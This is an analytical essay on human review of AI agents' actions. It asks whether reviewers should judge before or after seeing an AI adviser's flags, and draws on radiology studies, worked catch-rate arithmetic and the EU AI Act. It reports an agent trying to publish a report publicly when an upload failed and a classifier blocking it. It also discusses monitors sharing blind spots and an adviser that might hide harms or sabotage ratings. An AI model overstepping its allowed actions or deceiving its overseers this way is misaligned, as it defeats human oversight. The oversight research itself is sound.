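No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people checking an AI model's work to receive an adviser's help either before or after making a provisional judgement. Saunders, McAleese, Tufano, Jain, Xu, Shi and their colleagues all gave help at the start of the assisted review. None of them first collected a provisional judgement from the same person, so they could not count how often advice made someone abandon a correct answer.

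These researchers planted faults in the work or relied on the adviser's own mistakes. They did not replace good advice with bad advice, as researchers did in several experiments with clinicians. The paired arguments in the DeepMind study come closest to planting bad advice, because one side always argued for the wrong verdict.

A few studies vary something close to the timing of AI help. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) had developers review code once with the AI's findings presented first and once with an assistant that answered only when asked. With the second assistant, reviewers kept to their usual routine and examined all the code. But the study was designed to explore developers' experiences, and developers could ask for help before reaching their own judgement.

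*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials at Meta, in which an AI proposed code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the proposals, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. Hiding the proposals from reviewers by default removed the delay. Meta tested whether to show reviewers the proposals, which came after their comments, but did not test when to show them.

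In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people first judged whether an AI's plan and draft were ready to use. They then went through one of several randomly assigned steps meant to make them think harder, or continued without one. Everyone gave the first judgement, so the experiment can't show what effect judging first had.

Evidence from other decisions gives some reason to expect a benefit from having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* describes requiring this in one-off decisions as a more reliable remedy for automation bias than explanations. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the idea on answers where the AI is confident and wrong.

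Researchers have randomised the timing of AI help in creative work. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared writers who used a language model before thinking of their own ideas with writers who used it afterwards. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) varied when teams had access to AI. Human raters' scores for the teams' proposals differed by 0.59 standard deviations between early and late access, but scores from a panel of ten AI models barely differed. These studies tested coming up with ideas rather than finding faults, but the disagreement between human and AI raters is a reason not to rely on AI judges alone to measure the effect of timing.

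A direct test would be affordable. Suppose that people correct 21% of an adviser's errors when they see its answer first, and 26% when they judge first. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs roughly

- judgements on questions the adviser gets wrong: 15.7 × 0.235 × 0.765 ÷ 0.05² = about 1,130
- judgements in all, if the adviser is wrong on 35% of questions: 1,130 ÷ 0.35 = about 3,200

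The two groups together would need about 6,400 judgements, less than a fifth of the number Shi and colleagues collected. The real requirement would be higher because judgements by the same person, or on the same question, tend to be alike, but even three times as many would be fewer than Shi and colleagues collected.

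## What carries over to human oversight of advanced models

Until someone runs such an experiment, advice about when a reviewer should see an adviser's output rests on inference, mostly from radiology. It is fairly safe to infer that reviewers can follow wrong advice, because people who check AI work have already done so, much as radiologists did. Claims about the best order are less safe, because they depend on how accurate the adviser is compared with the reviewer and on what the organisation does when the two disagree.

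### Findings that should carry over, and on what condition

Wrong advice will probably do harm wherever checking it takes much more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in a second or two, but someone told that a long program is safe might need a day to check. Wrong advice may therefore do more harm in AI oversight than it did in radiology.

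If a record is too long to read in full, a reviewer with flags will probably also read the flagged steps and skim the rest, much as marks narrowed where radiologists looked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that supervising an agent means keeping track of a large and varied stream of information. Skimming is sensible when the adviser is good, but it gives little protection against harms the adviser doesn't flag. This effect is probably small in a record of 20 lines.

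The veterinary radiologists who decided first revised only about 5% of the answers that the AI disputed. This is probably the radiology figure that is least safe to apply to oversight of advanced models, because those radiologists saw only a score and a flag. An adviser that reviews an agent's work can identify the faulty line and explain what is wrong with it, and the reviewer can then check. Physicians who received reasons revised far more often. Low revision rates should therefore carry over to advisers that give only a verdict, but perhaps not to those that point to evidence.

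Second reading's small advantage over concurrent reading depends on radiologists being able to read the whole image competently without help. People who oversee AI agents often cannot do the equivalent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. A provisional judgement based on such checks would be of little use, even if sincere. The participants' confidence also stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot, which is a reason not to let reviewers choose when they need help.

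The prevalence effect should hold too, and may be stronger, since seriously harmful actions are presumably rarer than cancers in a screening programme.

CAD looked better on test sets than in clinics, and the same could happen with AI assistance for overseeing advanced models. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most writing on AI oversight as either purely conceptual or based on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Such studies seldom test a reviewer four hours into a shift with a queue of records waiting.

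### What the reviewer knows that the adviser does not

Deciding before seeing the advice protects the reviewer's independent knowledge, so it helps most when the reviewer knows something the adviser doesn't. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier that checks Claude's actions blocked the attempt. Whether publishing a report does harm depends on what is in it and who may read it. An employee may already know this, while a classifier has to obtain the information.

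This kind of advantage can shrink quickly. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

Something similar may explain an early success of human oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many people relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they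 did not.

That strategy can produce an impressive team without anyone judging an argument. Suppose that a person knows 40% of the answers for certain, and the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and on the rest:

- model right on 70%: the team gets 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82%, a gain of 12 points
- model right on 95%: the team gets 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 97%, a gain of 2 points

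Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with 192 people on questions chosen to be hard for non-specialists, where the model was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

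Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's advice lose the most accuracy when the AI is far more accurate than they are. Berger and colleagues show this with a model that separates how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice in general. They compare taking advice with a rule that combines independent judgements and has a human break ties. When the AI is much more accurate, a person who accepts nearly all its advice can beat the rule, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad. The model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and people could have matched or beaten the rule just by accepting more advice.

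Asking people to decide before they see the AI's assistance also makes little sense when nobody can do the check unaided. Users of coding agents do approve actions one by one, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the difficulty when it calls approval of every action impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. But paid testers who reviewed actions this way blocked fewer than a seventh of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted, so there would have been little benefit in waiting for their first judgements.

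### A worked example

Suppose that an organisation reviews 10,000 records of an agent's actions, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer working alone catches 60% of the harmful ones, and an adviser model flags 80%. Their errors are independent. All of these figures are assumptions. The number of harmful records caught is then

- if the two judge separately and a flag from either sends the record to arbitration: 100 − 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 92
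- if the reviewer sees the flags first, accepts every correct one and searches the unflagged records half as well: 80 + 20 × 0.3 = 86
- if the reviewer decides first, then accepts only 5% of the correct flags on harms they had missed: 60 + 40 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 61.6, or about 62

Deciding first gives by far the worst result here, although it keeps the reviewer's first judgement independent. The adviser flags 32 harms that the reviewer missed, and the reviewer dismisses about 30 of them. Berger and colleagues found that people accepted, on average, 34% of correct advice that contradicted them. At that rate, reviewers would catch 71 harms. They would have to accept 81% of such advice to match the 86.

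The total of 86 is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer accepts every correct flag. If the adviser also flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless records, the reviewer sees 990 false flags and 80 correct ones, and radiologists facing similar odds dismissed many correct marks. If the reviewer still recognises 60% of the 80 flagged harms unprompted and accepts a share *a* of the flags on the other 32, the total is 48 + 32*a* + 6. Showing the flags first then beats deciding first only if *a* is above about 24%.

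Arbitration has its own weak point. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless records and the adviser 10%, the arbiter also receives

- 9,900 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) = about 1,436 harmless records

or nearly 16 for every harmful one. The figure of 92 counts harmful records that reach the arbiter, who may wave some of them through. Under Berger and colleagues' rule, shared flags stand and a second person judges the disputed records from scratch. If that person also catches 60%, with independent errors, the total is 48 + 44 × 0.6 = 74.

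Whether reviewers see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement doesn't alone determine how many harms an organisation catches. The organisation also needs a rule for handling disagreements between reviewers and the AI, and people who are good at resolving them.

### Where radiology is a poor guide

A biopsy usually shows whether a suspicious mass is cancer, and a missed cancer often turns up within a few years. An organisation can find out whether an AI agent deleted a file, but it may never find out whether a plan contained deliberate sabotage or whether an answer was an honest mistake. Checking the records that both reviewer and adviser passed is of limited help. In the example, they passed about 8,470 records, 8 of which were harmful. A random audit of 500 would contain about 0.5 harmful records on average, and the auditor might miss a harmful record even if the sample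 included one.

The harms agents cause are also more varied than breast cancers. Developers can train and test mammography software on thousands of known cancers. An adviser's 80% figure would come from tests on harms people had already anticipated, so it would be weak evidence of how the adviser performs on a new kind. If only 1 record in 10,000 were harmful, the arbiter would receive about 1,450 harmless records for each harmful one, so the adviser would need a far lower false-alarm rate to be useful.

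The assumption of independent errors is the most doubtful part of the example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Models gave too high a mark when grading less accurate models, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable.

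Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Take two such judges that are each wrong 8% of the time:

- both wrong if independent: 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%
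- both wrong at 7.7 times that rate: about 4.9%
- chance that the second is wrong when the first is: 4.9 ÷ 8, or about 60%

Some of the overlap in errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. But if much of it is real, an adviser from another company offers less protection than it seems to. The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, which were much less accurate. Adding small models to a panel of the three leading models made the majority vote more accurate on one dataset but not on the other.

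Hossain and colleagues studied judges, not an adviser checking an agent, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that an adviser will tend to miss harms that arise because the overseen model assessed an action as acceptable. The table shows what happens in the example if the adviser flags fewer harms and reviewers trust it as much as before.

| Share of harms the adviser flags | Caught, flags first | Caught, reviewer decides first | Reach arbitration, either flag |
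|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86 | 62 | 92 |
| 50% | 65 | 61 | 80 |
| 20% | 44 | 60 | 68 |
| 0% | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Showing reviewers the adviser's flags before they decide works better than having them decide first, until the adviser's share falls to about 44%. Below that, reviewers would do better to ignore the adviser, but they would have to know that its share had fallen that low.

The bottom row also describes an adviser that deliberately hides one class of harm. Mammography software makes mistakes but doesn't try to mislead anyone, whereas Jain and colleagues warn that future models might sabotage the rating process. Such an adviser could perform excellently on every harm the organisation tests for but fail to report the one it is hiding, or it could raise false alarms to distract reviewers. Persuasive advisers are a danger even when they aren't planning sabotage. Recchia and colleagues cite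 a study by Khan and colleagues in which models argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate.

Finally, both the AI adviser and the people it advises change over time. Anthropic's stronger classifier missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught, so a reviewer who had learned the old one's weak spots would have had to learn some new ones. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of unaided individuals rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, and by then the kind of help that had worked earlier no longer did. A radiology department may use one version of its software for years, but a result about the best order of advice for one pair of models might not hold after the next release.

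### Help at once, or help later

The best argument for showing AI assistance immediately is that much of it otherwise goes unused. Reviewers who have finished a record have little reason to reopen it, and the AI may be right in most of the remaining disagreements. Early help also lets reviewers check records too long for anyone to search alone. In radiology, showing the AI's score early may explain part of the MASAI trial's large gain in cancers found.

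Early help need not weaken people's skills, either. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical novices diagnosed lung cancer on CT scans. Those who had an AI's help for the first 15 cases were 10 percentage points more accurate on the next 15, without help, than those who had never had it. But the study was short and its participants were beginners with a lot to learn, so experts might still lose skill over a year of such help.

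The best argument for having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's has more to do with errors that testing has missed than with average accuracy. Organisations keep people in the process partly in case the model makes such errors. If reviewers always see the model's verdict first, they are weakest at catching these errors, and the records don't show this, because agreement looks the same whether the reviewer checked the verdict or merely followed it. A judgement recorded beforehand shows what reviewers catch on their own and how often they drop a correct finding after seeing the model's verdict.

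Both arguments seem partly right, but they apply to different cases. When the adviser's mistakes are ordinary and an organisation has measured them, early help will usually catch more. When the organisation is worried about a shared blind spot or a dishonest adviser, it is worth losing a few points of average accuracy to get a judgement that the adviser could not have influenced. What the organisation shows early also matters, since Jain and colleagues' raters did best when they saw evidence without a verdict.

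Better displays alone may not fix the problems with either order. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked an agent's work with an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Four ways to arrange the check

An organisation can require reviewers to make a provisional judgement before they see help on a random sample of records, and show help at once on the rest. This adds little work and measures what reviewers can still do alone. But a purely random sample contains too few harmful records. In the example, 500 records would include 5 harmful ones, and catching 3 of them would be very weak evidence of a reviewer's ability. A sample of 250 flagged and 250 unflagged records, in random order, would include about 19 harmful ones. Reviewers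 must not know which records the adviser flagged until they have answered.

Another option is safety-net alerts on records that the reviewer has passed. Suppose that a stricter threshold lets the adviser flag 50% of harms and only 1% of harmless records:

- alerts on harmful records: 40 × 0.5 = 20
- alerts on harmless records: 9,900 × 0.95 × 0.01 = about 94

If reviewers accept half of the correct alerts, they catch a total of 70 harmful records. That is fewer than the 86 caught in the example when flags are shown first, but it requires only 114 second looks, and reviewers do a full first reading. If they accept only a quarter of the correct alerts, the total falls to 65. Reviewers could still infer something from the absence of an alert. If they learn that an alert follows most of their mistakes, they may become less careful on the first look.

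Independent judgements with arbitration have the best potential performance but require the most work, about 1,528 extra reviews in the example. Arbiters also need to make different mistakes from the first reviewers. He and colleagues simulated panels in which a third person broke ties, and found that novices who had the AI while diagnosing shared fewer errors than unaided novices, although people who use the same AI seem likely to come to share its errors. Panels of unaided novices fell short of what independent errors would have given by 0.06 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.02 for novices who had the AI while diagnosing and 0.07 for those who had it only in training. Perhaps having the AI while diagnosing removed mistakes that beginners have in common. Nobody has tested this with experts checking AI agents.

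The other arrangement is to plant known faults and count how many of them reviewers catch, which partly makes up for having no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the right answer. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, lists a version of this as an option called mystery shopping, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. Anthropic's swapped command was the same kind of test, and approving it could do no damage.

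Measuring a catch rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 planted faults (3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1²). Planting them all among 10,000 records would nearly double the share of harmful records from 1% and make reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading them over 100,000 records would raise that share only to about 1.1%. An organisation can plant faults in the agent's records, wrong verdicts in the adviser's output, or both. Planting both together would show how reviewers cope when the adviser misses something. However, an organisation can plant only faults that someone has imagined, and reviewers may learn to recognise the style of the people who write them.

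Planted faults and sampled first judgements mainly measure how well reviewers perform, while alerts and arbitration catch harms. An organisation that used only alerts and arbitration would not know whether its reviewers were still contributing anything.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, not to advanced models as such. A company that reviews a coding agent's commands would be outside it unless the agent formed part of a high-risk system.

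Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify whether users should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's advice. On a plain reading, a provider could warn users about automation bias, give them an override button, and still show every recommendation before they had looked at the case. There is only weak evidence that warnings or training prevent over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it is to enforce the requirement to enable users to stay aware of the bias. A regulator could more easily check whether reviewers catch planted errors than whether they are aware of automation bias.

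The article comes closer to prescribing a reading procedure for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Both people check a match that the system has already proposed, so the system can influence both judgments even if neither person influences the other. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will do so for 4% when their errors are independent, and for up to 20% when the same misleading resemblance persuades them both. The rule also guards only against false matches, because the two people never see a match that the system fails to propose.

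None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards could still go further than the article and call for providers to measure how often overseers catch the system's errors under the display order the provider recommends, much as the FDA asks for a reader study that fits the intended use.
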